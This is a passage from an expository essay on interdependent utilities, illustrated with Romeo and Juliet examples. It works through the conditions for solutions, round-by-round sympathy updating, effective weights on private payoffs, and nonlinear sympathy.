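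Among these transformations, changes of unit keep the equations linear. As we saw, they don't affect the product of a couple's weights, and they don't affect the product around any other loop either. If we multiply agent i's numbers by a positive factor d_i, the weight a_ij becomes a_ij d_i/d_j, and the factors cancel around a loop. The determinants of all the subgroups and the spectral radius therefore stay the same. The sum of each agent's weights does change, so the dominant diagonal test has to allow a choice of units, but the other tests don't need to.

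In practice, someone also has to estimate the weights. Simon and colleagues extend their two-person model to larger groups and report that some of the conditions become harder to check and the preferences harder to assess. They find that modeling and assessment become much simpler if people are altruistic because they belong to a common group and their preferences meet one further condition. The dominant diagonal test can also save some work, because if everyone measures happiness in the same units and each person's weights add up to less than 1, we don't need to know how each person divides those weights among the others.

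### Love and hatred together

When some weights are negative, we can no longer require every entry of the inverse to be non-negative. If Tybalt hates Romeo, a better dinner for Romeo should make Tybalt less happy. It may also make people who are fond of Tybalt less happy, even if they have nothing against Romeo. But we can still expect people to be made happier by their own good fortune.

Heifetz and colleagues assume that I − A is a P-matrix, a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. This is the Hawkins-Simon condition applied to weights of any sign, which requires checking the minor for every subgroup of agents. In the linear case, the effect of an agent's own private payoff on its total utility is the determinant of I − A without that agent's row and column, divided by the determinant of I − A. Both are positive if I − A is a P-matrix, so nobody loses when their own payoff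 improves. The effect of one agent's payoff on another's total utility, which is an off-diagonal entry of the inverse of I − A, may be positive or negative.

To see why every subgroup matters, suppose Romeo and Juliet each give the other a weight of 2. Romeo also gives Tybalt a weight of 2, but Tybalt hates him and gives him a weight of −2. Juliet and Tybalt are indifferent to each other. The loop between Romeo and Juliet contributes 4 and the loop between Romeo and Tybalt contributes −4. These cancel, so the determinant for all three is 1, the same as for people with no feelings for each other. The spectral radius is zero, and repeated reactions stop after a few rounds.

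Even so, if Tybalt's dinner improves by one unit, his total utility falls by 3. Romeo's rises by 2 and Juliet's by 4, and Romeo's extra happiness lowers Tybalt's utility by 4, which is more than he gained from the food. This happens because the couple's own determinant is −3. With Tybalt's happiness held fixed, Romeo and Juliet's weights on each other are too high. The determinant and spectral radius of the whole group don't reveal this because of Tybalt's hatred, but they would if all three were benevolent.

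Heifetz and colleagues interpret the P-matrix condition as "non-explosive mutual affection", using a result that Gale and Nikaido proved in 1965. If people's beliefs about each other's happiness change, perhaps up for some and down for others, each person's own happiness changes in response. When I − A is a P-matrix, then for every such change in beliefs, at least one person's happiness moves less than people believed or moves in the opposite direction. At the dinner party with weights of 0.6, a belief that everyone is 1 unit happier would make everyone 1.2 units happier, which is more than people believed. With weights of 0.4, everyone would be only 0.8 units happier.

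In the 2026 revision of their paper, Heifetz and colleagues call the condition "non-reinforcing mutual affection" instead. The new name is more accurate, because a P-matrix does not guarantee that repeated reactions settle down, as we saw with weights of 2 and −2. We need a stronger condition to exclude such cases. Heifetz and colleagues consider requiring a spectral radius below 1 for the whole group and for every subgroup. They find this plausible, because otherwise a slight misjudgment of each other's happiness would not correct itself. Another stronger condition is a dominant diagonal, where we ignore the signs of the weights when we add them up. Either condition implies that I − A is a P-matrix, but not the reverse. For benevolent agents, all these conditions are equivalent.

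The difference can be large in a group of enemies. If n people all hate each other with a weight of −w, working out the determinants shows that I − A is a P-matrix whenever w is below 1, however large the group is. Three friends with weights of 0.6 have a reversed solution, while three enemies with weights of −0.6 and private payoffs of 1 each have a total utility of about 0.45. As we'd expect, a better dinner for one enemy raises that person's total by about 1.8 and lowers each of the others' by about 0.7. Adding more enemies does not reverse these effects, because my enemy's enemy loses when my enemy gains, which partly offsets the effect on me. The stronger conditions still require w to be below 1/(n − 1), as they do for friends. If the three enemies each start from a total of 1 and keep reacting to one another, their totals go to −0.2, then 1.24, then −0.49, moving further from the solution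 each time.

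## Why the regress ends: sympathy counted round by round

So far we have found total utilities by solving everyone's equations together. In the puzzle, though, he reacts to her, she reacts to his reaction, and so on without end. We can follow these reactions one round at a time.

Suppose that at first Romeo and Juliet each feel only the pleasure of their own dinner, worth 10 to him and 4 to her. In every round, each recalculates their total by adding the pleasure of their own dinner to the other's latest total multiplied by a weight of 0.5. The first round gives Romeo 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 and Juliet 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

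| Round | Romeo's total | Juliet's total | Romeo's shortfall | Juliet's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 15.625 | 11.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The rounds never stop, but they add less and less, and the totals approach 16 and 12, the same numbers that solve the equations.

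### What each round adds

Written out in full, the totals are

U = v + Av + A²v + A³v + …

The first term, v, is the pleasure each person takes in their own dinner. The second, Av, is the pleasure each takes in the other's dinner, which is 2 for Romeo and 5 for Juliet. The third, A²v, adds 2.5 to Romeo's total because he enjoys Juliet's enjoyment of his dinner. The fourth, A³v, adds a smaller amount, 0.5, for his pleasure in her pleasure in his pleasure in her dinner.

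To check that this sum solves the equations, we can stop it after A^k v and multiply it by I − A. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving v − A^(k+1) v. If A^(k+1) v shrinks towards zero as k grows, the full sum satisfies (I − A)U = v.

In a larger group, each power of A sums the chains of sympathy of one length. When three people all care about each other, there are two chains of one link starting from Romeo, four of two links and eight of three, since a chain can pass through the same person more than once. The number of chains doubles every round, so the additions shrink only if each weight is below one half. Weights of 0.6 therefore work for a couple but not for three people.

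If nobody's feelings are returned, even indirectly, the chains of sympathy end. In the chain of three, the grandmother's total rises from 1 to 6 to 31 and then stops changing.

Simon and colleagues conclude that two people who share each other's pleasures without end need not finish equally happy. In the table, the gap between Romeo and Juliet goes from 6 to 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, and settles at 4.

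The totals grow from 14 units of dinner to 28 units of happiness partly because of the scale used. Simon and colleagues make each person's total a weighted average of that person's own payoff and the other's total. If each part counts for half, Romeo's total is 8 and Juliet's is 6, which add up to 14 again. The rounds still go on forever, and both people rank all dinners as before.

### Hume's mirrors

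David Hume described such a series in words in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another", and that passions, sentiments and opinions may reverberate between them and decay by degrees too small to notice. His example is a rich man who enjoys his possessions. A beholder sympathizes with that enjoyment and feels pleasure and esteem. The rich man perceives this and is more pleased than before, which gives the beholder a new reason for esteem. Hume calls this "a third rebound of the original pleasure", and says that further reflections are hard to tell apart because they are faint and confused.

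In our notation, with the rich man as agent 1, the original pleasure is v_1, the beholder's share of it is b v_1, the part that returns to the rich man is ab v_1, and the third rebound is ab² v_1. The match is imperfect because Hume's rich man enjoys being esteemed, which is different from being glad that the beholder is happy. Hume observes that the reflections may decay, but gives no condition for it. If both weights are 0.5, the third rebound is an eighth of the original pleasure. If both are 0.95, it is still about 86 percent, so faintness would not be what made the later images hard to tell apart.

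### How many rounds matter

In each round, Romeo's shortfall is half of Juliet's from the round before, and hers is half of his. His shortfall therefore falls unevenly, from 6 to 4 to 1.5, but the larger of the two is halved every time, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. In general, every round multiplies the list of shortfalls by A, so in the long run they shrink per round by a factor equal to the spectral radius of A. For a couple with equal weights, the spectral radius is the weight, and the larger shortfall shrinks by exactly that factor from the start.

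Reducing the shortfall to a fraction ε of its original size takes about ln ε / ln ρ rounds, where ρ is the spectral radius.

| Shortfall still remaining | Rounds needed at 0.5 | Rounds needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 14 |
| 10 percent | 4 | 45 |
| 1 percent | 7 | 90 |

With weights of 0.5, three rounds give Romeo 15 of his 16 units. With weights of 0.95, his total in the solution is about 142, but three rounds give him only 26 and seven give him less than 48. So if people stop thinking about each other's feelings after a few rounds, the solution is fairly accurate for mild affection but greatly overstates the totals when affection is strong.

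The starting point does not affect the result when the spectral radius is below 1. If Romeo starts out wrongly convinced that Juliet is miserable, the rounds shrink his error at the same rate as any other shortfall.

### A limit or a solution

So far it has made no difference whether we define total utilities as the numbers that solve the equations, as Bergstrom does, or as the limit of repeated updating, as Jamison does. Jamison starts from the private payoffs, which he describes as the utilities of thoughtless players who have not yet realized that anyone else is there, and has everyone recalculate indefinitely. If the totals converge, their limit solves the equations, because recalculating no longer changes it. But the equations can also have solutions that updating does not reach, and Jamison would discard those.

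In his example with payoffs of 1 and weights of 2, updating takes each player from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on without bound, although the equations have the solution −1. These values are the running totals of the series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is 1 + x + x² + … with x = 2. When x lies between −1 and 1, that series adds up to 1/(1 − x). At x = 2 the formula still gives −1, but the series has no sum.

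Jamison gives two further reasons for using the limit. It directly reflects the idea behind such utilities, which is that people take each other's welfare into account and revise their own. Also, updating from a given start has at most one limit, while some systems of equations have several solutions. For a couple with weights of 1 and payoffs of 10 and −10, the equations have infinitely many solutions, but updating alternates forever between (10, −10) and (0, 0), so the couple has no total utilities by Jamison's definition.

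For two players with linear sympathy, he proves that the limit exists whenever both weights lie between −1 and 1. His proof requires only that the product of the weights lie in that range, so it also covers two players with weights of 3 and 0.2.

Pearce used a similar process for a narrower purpose, to check whether a solution moves in a believable direction. That check doesn't require defining utility as the end of a process. In the passage that Ray and Vohra quote, he supposes that both weights are 2 and that one person's consumption falls by one unit. That person's utility should first fall by 1, then the other's by 2, then the first person's by a further 4. If we continue, the first person's total loss grows from 1 to 5, 21 and then 85 units, while the solution of the equations has that person gaining a third of a unit. Pearce concluded that one might call this instability.

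Ray and Vohra report that Samuelson distinguished levels of utility in 1981. A person's first-order utility depends only on that person's own goods, and second-order utility depends on everybody's first-order utilities. Third-order utility would depend on the person's own goods and other people's second-order utilities, and so on. In the linear case these levels are the rows of our first table: (10, 4), then (12, 9), then (14.5, 10). Samuelson did not follow them to the end. He doubted that this was worth doing, because if the process converges, each person's utility will be a function of all the first-order utilities anyway.

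He was right about the form of the answer, since every row of the table depends only on the two dinners. For Romeo and Juliet, we could stop at the second level. Romeo's second-order utility is v_1 + 0.5 v_2, and his total utility in the limit is four thirds of that, so the two rank all dinners in the same order. But if Romeo cares about Juliet, Juliet cares about the Nurse, and Romeo has no direct feelings about the Nurse, then the Nurse's dinner has no weight in his utility after one round of sympathy and some weight after two. Samuelson's general form allows us to write that weight into Romeo's second-order function, but we would have to know it first, and we can find it by solving the interdependent equations.

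Simon and colleagues solve directly for a point at which all the utilities are consistent, instead of tracing the rounds. They compare this, with some reservations, to Nash's method of solving for a game's equilibrium instead of following a sequence of best responses. Solving directly can still give solutions like −1, so they need a further restriction on the weights to rule these out.

### Love met by hatred

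For benevolent agents, the choice of definition has little effect, because updating converges exactly when the solution is unique and sensible, and its limit is that solution. Bergstrom's 1999 article concerns benevolent systems, so he and Jamison have almost no grounds for disagreement there. The definitions give different results when one person loves the other but is hated in return.

If Romeo's weight on Juliet is 3 and hers on him is −2, with dinners still worth 10 and 4, the product of the weights is −6. The pair therefore passes the P-matrix test, and the only solution is about 3.1 for Romeo and −2.3 for Juliet. As with weights of 2 and −2, this solution moves in the expected directions when either dinner improves.

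Updating from the private payoffs gives (22, −16), then (−38, −40), then (−110, 80), then (250, 224). His pleasure at her dinner makes her angry, her anger makes him miserable, his misery pleases her, and the cycle begins again on a larger scale. Every two rounds, each person's deviation from the solution grows sixfold and changes sign. By Jamison's definition this couple has no total utilities, because the rounds never reach the solution, even though it exists. The solution also fails the robustness check that Heifetz and colleagues consider, since the rounds enlarge a slight misjudgment of Juliet's mood instead of correcting it.

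The result depends on how people react, however. The rounds above assume that each person moves all the way to the new total at once. Suppose instead that in every round each moves only a fraction t of the way. The distance from the solution, measured in suitable units, is then multiplied by

√((1 − t)² + 6t²)

which is below 1 whenever t is less than two sevenths. If Romeo and Juliet move a tenth of the way each time, their swings shrink by about 7 percent a round and they settle at 3.1 and −2.3. Caution does not help a couple who love each other too much. With weights of 2 and 2, a rise in happiness that both share grows by a factor of 1 + t every round, so a smaller t only slows the explosion.

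For any two people, updating in small enough steps converges exactly when the product of their weights is below 1, which is the P-matrix condition. Three people can meet the P-matrix condition and still fail to converge. If Romeo hates Juliet, Juliet hates the Nurse and the Nurse hates Romeo, each with a weight of −3, every subgroup has a positive determinant, so the group meets the condition. Yet almost any misjudgment grows, however small the steps. For people with mixed feelings, a claim that updating "diverges" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how they update.

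### A process or a test

Some work on empathy suggests that the rounds describe something real. Ray and Vohra cite Vásquez and Weretka, who argue in a 2018 paper that interdependent utilities capture emotional contagion, in which people catch each other's moods, rather than empathy that works through beliefs about other people's intentions. Contagion requires very little knowledge. Suppose Romeo's mother cares about him but has never heard of Juliet. Juliet's dinner still affects the mother's total utility, because it affects Romeo and his mother can see how he is. The solved equations therefore give the mother a weight on Juliet's dinner, even though she doesn't know Juliet exists. In their 2026 revision, Heifetz and colleagues use a similar example to question whether the solved equations are always the natural description of such people.

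If the rounds are real, though, they take time. A couple with weights of 0.95 need ninety rounds to shrink the shortfall to 1 percent of its original size, and the pleasure of the spaghetti may fade before then. In that case the solution, which is also the limit of the rounds, would describe a mood that neither of them ever reaches.

We claim less if we use updating only as a test, because then nobody has to go through the rounds. We ask only whether the solution would survive a small mistake, or whether it moves in the direction that a chain of reactions would push it. Pearce uses updating this way, as do Heifetz and colleagues, and the test is enough to reject −1 for two happy people who love each other. It is a less convincing reason to reject 3.1 and −2.3 for Romeo and an embittered Juliet, since slower reactions would bring them to those values.

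Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it is bounded and has exactly one solution. They describe the merits of requiring coherence as "deeply contextual". They think the requirement can be defended when people really do respond to each other's happiness, though not in every case, because real feelings may have no consistent solution, several, or an unstable one. Coherence is a much stronger assumption when people respond to each other's actions and an economist has merely rewritten their payoffs as if they responded to each other's utilities. An unstable solution may then come from the rewriting rather than from anyone's feelings.

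## The reduced form: weights on private payoffs

Whether we solve the equations at once or follow the rounds to their limit, each person's total utility ends up as a weighted sum of private payoffs:

U = (I − A)^(-1) v

Economists call this the reduced form. We write B for the inverse, as Heifetz and colleagues do. Its entry b_ij is the effect of one more unit of agent j's private payoff on agent i's total utility. If Romeo and Juliet both have weights of 0.5, an extra unit of Romeo's pleasure from his own dinner adds 4/3 to his total utility, and an extra unit of Juliet's pleasure from hers adds 2/3.

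To see how he would trade his dinner against hers, we need the ratio of these two numbers. The effective weight of agent i on agent j is

w_ij = b_ij / b_ii

If b_ij is the weight agent i puts on agent j's private payoff, then b_ij/b_ii is how much of its own private payoff agent i would give up for one more unit of agent j's. Romeo would give up half a unit. Dividing all his weights by the weight on his own payoff doesn't change which dinners he prefers, as long as that weight is positive. Every b_ii is positive whenever I − A is a P-matrix.

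### Two agents: only the scale changes

With two agents, Romeo's total utility is (v_1 + a v_2)/(1 − ab), so his effective weight on Juliet's payoff equals his sympathy weight, a. Her weight on him, b, appears only in the denominator.

Suppose Romeo's weight on Juliet is 0.5 and he has to choose between two restaurants. One gives him a dinner worth 10 and her a dinner worth 4, and the other gives him 8 and her 9.

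| Juliet's weight on Romeo | Romeo's total at the first restaurant | Romeo's total at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| −2 | 6 | 6.25 |

He prefers the second restaurant in every row, even the one in which she hates him. The regress multiplies his utility, and therefore his expected utility, by 1/(1 − ab). When ab is below 1, this doesn't change his choices between fixed payoffs or between gambles. When ab is above 1, as with weights of 2 and 2, the factor is negative and reverses his ranking.

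This partly answers Bell and Keeney's worry about double counting. Some of Romeo's pleasure counts twice, but so does the same proportion of what he gets from Juliet's dinner, so the relative weight of the two dinners doesn't change. Her feelings for him matter to his choice only if they affect what she does in response. They also matter to anyone who adds his total to hers, because the scale of the totals then makes a difference.

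### Three agents: weights on people one doesn't care about

Suppose Romeo cares about Juliet with a weight of 0.5, Juliet cares about the Nurse with a weight of 0.5, and nobody has any other feelings. Juliet's total utility is then her own payoff plus half of the Nurse's. Romeo's total includes half of Juliet's:

U_Romeo = v_Romeo + 0.5 v_Juliet + 0.25 v_Nurse

Romeo has no direct concern for the Nurse, but he would give up a quarter of a unit of his own dinner to improve hers by one unit. In these models, one person's value can depend on another's even if the two never interact, which Simon and colleagues call a provocative trait. They note that this requires at least three people. When weights along a chain are above 1, indirect concern can exceed direct concern. With both weights at 5 in the chain of grandmother, daughter and grandchild, the grandmother's effective weight on the grandchild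 is 25.

For three agents in general, agent 1's effective weight on agent 2 is

w_12 = (a_12 + a_13 a_32) / (1 − a_23 a_32)

The numerator is agent 1's direct concern for agent 2 plus its indirect concern through agent 3. The denominator accounts for happiness that passes back and forth between agents 2 and 3. The weights that agents 2 and 3 give to agent 1 don't appear.

This holds for groups of any size: how others feel about Romeo never affects his effective weights. Whatever he gains from their pleasure in his happiness is a multiple of his own total utility. As in the two-person case, we can move it to the left-hand side, where it changes only the scale. To find his effective weights, we can therefore take him out of the group, solve everyone else's equations, and apply his direct weights to the result:

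w_1 = a_1 (I − A_−1)^(-1)

Here a_1 is the list of Romeo's sympathy weights on the others, and A_−1 is the weight matrix without his row and column. If removing Romeo leaves only Juliet, her total utility is just her private payoff, so his effective weight on her is a.

By contrast, how the others feel about each other changes Romeo's choices. Suppose he gives Juliet, the Nurse and his friend Mercutio a weight of 0.4 each. Juliet and the Nurse care about each other with weights of 0.5, but neither cares about Mercutio, nor he about them. One extra unit of pleasure from Juliet's dinner adds 4/3 to her total and 2/3 to the Nurse's. These add up to 2 units, so Romeo's effective weight on Juliet's payoff is 0.8, while his effective weight on Mercutio's is 0.4. If he has one portion of spaghetti to give away, he will give it to Juliet or the Nurse rather than Mercutio, although he is equally fond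 of all three.

Here the double counting affects a choice. One could say Romeo is right, since feeding Juliet makes two of his friends happier. But someone who thinks a person's dinner shouldn't count for more just because that person has friends will want Romeo to care about private payoffs directly.

### Equal weights

Suppose n agents all give each other the same sympathy weight, a. To find one agent's effective weights, we take that agent out, which leaves n − 1. Let S be the rise in the sum of their total utilities when one of them gains a unit of private payoff. Each unit of happiness in any of them adds a to each of the n − 2 others, so

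S = 1 + (n − 2)a S

and S = 1/(1 − (n − 2)a). The agent we took out gives a weight of a to each of these totals, so its effective weight on any other agent's payoff is

w = a / (1 − (n − 2)a)

| Number of agents | Upper limit on a | Sympathy weight a | Effective weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
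| 101 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

In a large group, people who put a very small weight on each other's happiness can still care a lot about each other's private payoffs. Each of the 101 people in the last row gives any other person's happiness a weight of less than a hundredth, yet would give up half a unit of private payoff to provide that person with one. Raising the weight on happiness by only a tenth, from 0.009 to 0.0099, makes the effective weight on private payoffs six times as large.

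As a approaches its upper limit of 1/(n − 1), the effective weight approaches 1, which would mean that each agent counts everyone's payoff equally with its own. At the limit the formula gives exactly 1, but the equations have no solution unless the payoffs happen to cancel. If a is above this limit but below 1/(n − 2), the effective weight is greater than 1 and the ranking reverses, because both numbers in the ratio are negative. At the dinner party with weights of 0.6, for example, the effective weight is 1.5. If a is above 1/(n − 2), the effective weight is negative, so each agent wants more for itself and less for the others.

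A single agent can easily be impartial. If Romeo has a weight of 1 on Juliet and she doesn't care about him, he weighs her private payoff equally with his own. The problem arises only when everyone tries to be impartial at once by caring about everyone's total utility. If they care directly about private payoffs instead, they can all weigh them equally.

### Weights that sum to one

So far an agent's own payoff has kept its full weight, however much the agent cares about others. In the other common convention, concern for others takes weight away from it:

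U_1 = (1 − s)v_1 + s U_2

U_2 = (1 − t)v_2 + t U_1

Here s is the share of Romeo's utility that comes from Juliet's total, and t is the share of hers that comes from his. Simon and colleagues use this form and solve it by substitution. For Romeo, the result is

U_1 = ((1 − s)v_1 + s(1 − t)v_2) / (1 − st)

The weights on v_1 and v_2 in this closed form also add up to 1, so his total utility always lies between the two private payoffs. His effective weight on Juliet's payoff is

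w_12 = s(1 − t) / (1 − s)

Romeo's effective weight on Juliet's dinner depends on t, which measures how much she cares about him. If s is 0.5, the weight is 1 when she is selfish (t = 0), 0.5 when t is 0.5, and 0.1 when t is 0.9. The more she cares about him, the less her dinner counts in his choices, because a better dinner adds less to her total utility.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that her feelings don't affect his choices. Either convention can describe any benevolent couple below the limit, given suitable units for their payoffs and totals. The conventions differ when Juliet becomes more caring. Under the earlier one, she enjoys her spaghetti as much as before and also enjoys his happiness. When the weights have to sum to one, she cares less about the spaghetti as she cares more about his happiness.

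The choice of convention can produce a result that looks like a finding about people. Jamison also uses weights that sum to one, for convenience, and observes that in a prisoner's dilemma it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with a caring one. In his example, a player can gain 3 units by making the other lose 9, and will decline if the effective weight on the other's payoff is above one third. With weights that sum to one, declining requires s to be above 0.25 if the other player is selfish, and above 0.4 if the other player's share is 0.5.

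The victim's caring changes the threshold because caring players give less weight to their own payoffs. Jamison's explanation is that a caring victim takes some consolation in the other player's gain, but this is also true under the earlier convention, where the threshold is a = 1/3 whether or not the victim cares. To find out whether real people behave this way, we would have to know whether those who care more about others care less about their own payoffs.

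Simon and colleagues work through a couple choosing a restaurant by how spicy its food is, on a scale x from 0 to 1. One partner likes spice, with a private payoff of √x, but gives the other's total utility a share of 0.8. The other partner dislikes spice, with a private payoff of 1 − x, and gives a share of 0.5. Solving the equations gives

U_1 = (1/3)v_1 + (2/3)v_2

U_2 = (1/6)v_1 + (5/6)v_2

The effective weights are therefore 2 and 0.2. If the partners were selfish, the first would want x = 1 and the second x = 0. Instead, their favorite levels are about 0.06 and 0.01, so they still disagree, but both want food that is barely spicy. If the second partner stopped caring about the first, the first partner's favorite level would fall from 0.06 to about 0.016, because the second partner's dislike of spice would then count for more.

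### Toward a shared ranking

However much the couple care about each other, they will not agree completely if each still gives some weight to their own dinner. They rank all combinations of dinners in the same way only if her effective weight on him multiplied by his on her equals 1. When each person's weights sum to one, this product is st, which is below 1 unless both ignore their own dinners entirely.

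But the two rankings can be nearly the same. If Romeo keeps a weight of 0.01 on his own dinner and Juliet keeps 0.03 on hers, his effective weight on her payoff is 2.97 and her effective weight on his is 0.32. Both count her dinner about three times as much as his. Both rankings favor her because she has kept three times as much weight on her own dinner as he has on his.

For a larger group, suppose each person's total utility puts weight 1 − s on their own private payoff and weight s on other people's total utilities, divided among them in fixed proportions. We can picture a token that starts with Romeo. Whoever holds it keeps it for good with probability 1 − s and otherwise passes it to someone they care about, chosen with probabilities equal to those proportions. Romeo's total utility is the expected private payoff of the person who ends up with the token, because the probabilities at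 each step match the weights in the holder's utility equation.

If s is close to 1, the token changes hands many times before anyone keeps it. In a group that forms a single cluster, who starts with the token then hardly affects who ends up keeping it. Everyone's total utility therefore approaches the same weighted average of private payoffs, so they come to rank outcomes the same way.

Suppose Romeo and the Nurse each care only about Juliet, and Juliet divides her concern equally between them. The table gives the weights on the three dinners in Romeo's total utility and in Juliet's, in the order Romeo, Juliet, Nurse.

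| Share s given to others | Weights in Romeo's total | Weights in Juliet's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.31, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.24, 0.53, 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.26, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Limit as s tends to 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |

The shared ranking gives Juliet's dinner twice the weight of Romeo's because she receives more of the group's concern, though she may be no hungrier or more deserving than he is. The outcome is even less fair if the Nurse is selfish while the shares that Romeo and Juliet give to others approach 1. Once the Nurse gets the token, she never passes it on, so Romeo and Juliet end up ranking outcomes by her dinner alone. Greater altruism narrows the range of disagreement in these cases, but the agreement need not be just.

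If s is exactly 1, nobody ever keeps the token, so private payoffs don't count. Each person's total utility is then an average of other people's totals, and in a connected group everyone must have the same total, which can be any number. Private payoffs still matter when s is 0.99, because although each holder keeps the token with a probability of only 0.01, it passes through about a hundred holders on average. Simon and colleagues exclude the case in which both members of a couple give their own payoffs no weight.

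Simon and colleagues also mention a 1978 model by Lehrer in which people reach exact agreement. Each person assigns weights to the members of a group and keeps revising them, and everyone arrives at the same weights if every person influences every other, directly or indirectly. In the equations here, each person's own payoff is added again in every round with weight 1 − s, so people's rankings stay different. They note that Lehrer's model concerns social preferences, meaning views about what is good for the group, rather than individual preferences.

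### From payoff weights back to utility weights

We may also know how people weigh each other's private payoffs and want to find the sympathy weights that would produce this. For two people whose effective weights multiply to less than 1, the sympathy weights are the same numbers. For three people, agent 1's sympathy weight on agent 3 is

a_13 = (w_13 − w_12 w_23) / (1 − w_23 w_32)

The formula subtracts the concern that already reaches agent 3 through agent 2. Suppose Romeo cares about Juliet's private payoff and no one else's, Juliet cares only about the Nurse's, and both weights are w. His sympathy weight on Juliet is w, but this brings in w² of the Nurse's payoff through her. To cancel it, he must give the Nurse's total utility a weight of −w²:

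U_Romeo = v_Romeo + w U_Juliet − w² U_Nurse

If w is 0.5, the weight is −0.25, even though Romeo has nothing against the Nurse. He wants Juliet to enjoy her dinner but doesn't care about her affection for the Nurse.

The negative weight corresponds to a difference in behavior. Suppose a proposal would make Juliet's dinner worse by 1 unit and the Nurse's better by 4. Juliet loses 1 and gains half of 4, so she is in favor, and so is the Nurse. Romeo's own dinner stays the same, but he objects because Juliet will enjoy her food less.

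Romeo therefore isn't altruistic by the definition in Hori's *利他性と効用相互依存*, a Japanese version of his 2001 article. Under this definition, an altruistic person favors any change that everybody else prefers and that leaves his or her own consumption the same. Hori observes that positive weights on other people's private payoffs, which Edgeworth and later Kenneth Arrow used to represent sympathy, don't guarantee this when the others are altruistic too.

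He also gives a general rule for converting weights on private payoffs into sympathy weights. The weights on private payoffs form a matrix C, with each agent's weight on its own payoff on the diagonal. The sympathy weight a_ij is minus the entry in row i and column j of the inverse of C, divided by the inverse's diagonal entry in row i. The agents are altruistic in his sense exactly when C meets the Hawkins-Simon condition and its inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal. For three people i, j and k with positive weights, the second requirement means that i's weight on j's payoff must be at least i's weight on k's payoff times k's weight on j's payoff, whichever person takes each role. The Romeo example fails this requirement because he puts no weight on the Nurse's dinner and would need a weight of at least w².

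His two-person example shows what happens when the Hawkins-Simon condition fails, as it does for the couple with utilities v_1 + 2v_2 and v_2 + 2v_1, who each prefer the smaller helping. To write Romeo's utility in terms of Juliet's total, we have to use

U_1 = −3v_1 + 2U_2

He would have to dislike his own dinner and put up with it only because it pleases her. Hori excludes such cases as pathological. The couple may be sensible, but they care about each other's dinners rather than each other's total utility.

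When n agents all have the same effective weight w, their sympathy weight is w/(1 + (n − 2)w). Ten people who count each other's payoffs half as much as their own must have sympathy weights of 0.1, as in the earlier table. If w is 1, the rows of C are identical, so C has no inverse and the conversion fails.

### Finding the weights

Simon and colleagues want to help people make decisions, so they need weights that an analyst can obtain by asking questions. They begin with weights on private payoffs because they can state which preferences justify those weights. For more than two people, an additive form requires that a person's trade-offs among some people's outcomes don't depend on the level at which the others' outcomes are fixed. This rules out any explicit concern for equality. Romeo, for example, can't care more about the Nurse's dinner when everyone else is eating better than she is.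 If everyone's preferences have this form, the same private payoff functions work for all of them if and only if the midvalue consistency condition holds across the whole group.

Their interview questions, however, are about total utility. An analyst might ask a woman whether she would cut her leisure this weekend from four hours to two if this raised her husband's overall satisfaction from the lowest possible level to the highest. She doesn't have to work out where his satisfaction comes from, or how much of it depends on hers. Once the analyst has both spouses' weights, the reduced form gives the weights on their hours of leisure. Converting between the two sets of weights requires only that the determinant of I − A is not zero, and weights of 2 and 2 also meet that condition. They rely on the usual practice of making nonnegative weights sum to one to exclude such cases.

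For larger groups, they propose adding the group as an extra agent. Each member cares about the group's success but not directly about the other members, and the group's success depends partly on how its members are doing. This works if each member ranks outcomes for everyone else in the same way as the group does, a condition they call group homogeneity. An analyst then needs one sympathy weight from each member instead of one for every pair.

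In their example, eight volunteers each put a weight of 0.75 on their own payoff and 0.25 on the group's total. In the group's total, the campaign's success has a weight of 0.6 and each volunteer's total has a weight of 0.05. Each volunteer's own payoff is highest when they do no work, but the campaign benefits from their time, with diminishing returns. If all must work the same hours, each prefers 1 percent of waking hours, or about an hour a week.

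The closed form gives a volunteer's utility as five sixths of the volunteer's own payoff plus one sixth of the campaign's, but it holds only when everyone works equally long. In general, the utility is 73/96 of the volunteer's own payoff, plus 1/96 of each other volunteer's and 1/6 of the campaign's. Relative to their own payoff, volunteers put a weight of 1/73 on each colleague's free time and 16/73 on the campaign, so they would give up sixteen times as much for the campaign as for any one colleague.

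## Nonlinear sympathy: several solutions or none

The reduced form assumes constant sympathy weights, so that Romeo gains as much when Juliet goes from content to delighted as when she goes from miserable to content. Real sympathy may weaken as the other person gets happier, level off, or turn into envy. To allow for this, we replace the weights with functions:

U_i = f_i(x_i, U_−i)

Here x_i is agent i's own situation, such as its dinner or its action, and U_−i is the list of everyone else's total utilities. In the linear case, f_i is a private payoff plus a weighted sum of those utilities. In general, f_i need not split into two separate parts like this. For example, a hungry Romeo may respond less to Juliet's mood than a well-fed one.

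Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, study players who catch each other's emotions. Ray and Vohra quote a two-person example from their work, in which each person's total utility is the square root of the other's:

U_1 = √U_2

U_2 = √U_1

Substituting one equation into the other shows that U_1 must equal its own fourth root, so U_1 is either 0 or 1. The system therefore has two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two people who love each other may both be happy or both be unhappy in otherwise identical circumstances.

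If we add a private payoff of 2 to each equation, the only solution is (4, 4). The two totals must be equal, because if Romeo's were higher than Juliet's, her equation would make her total higher than his. If s is the square root of the common total, then s² = 2 + s, so s is 2 or −1. A square root can't be negative, so s is 2 and both totals are 4.

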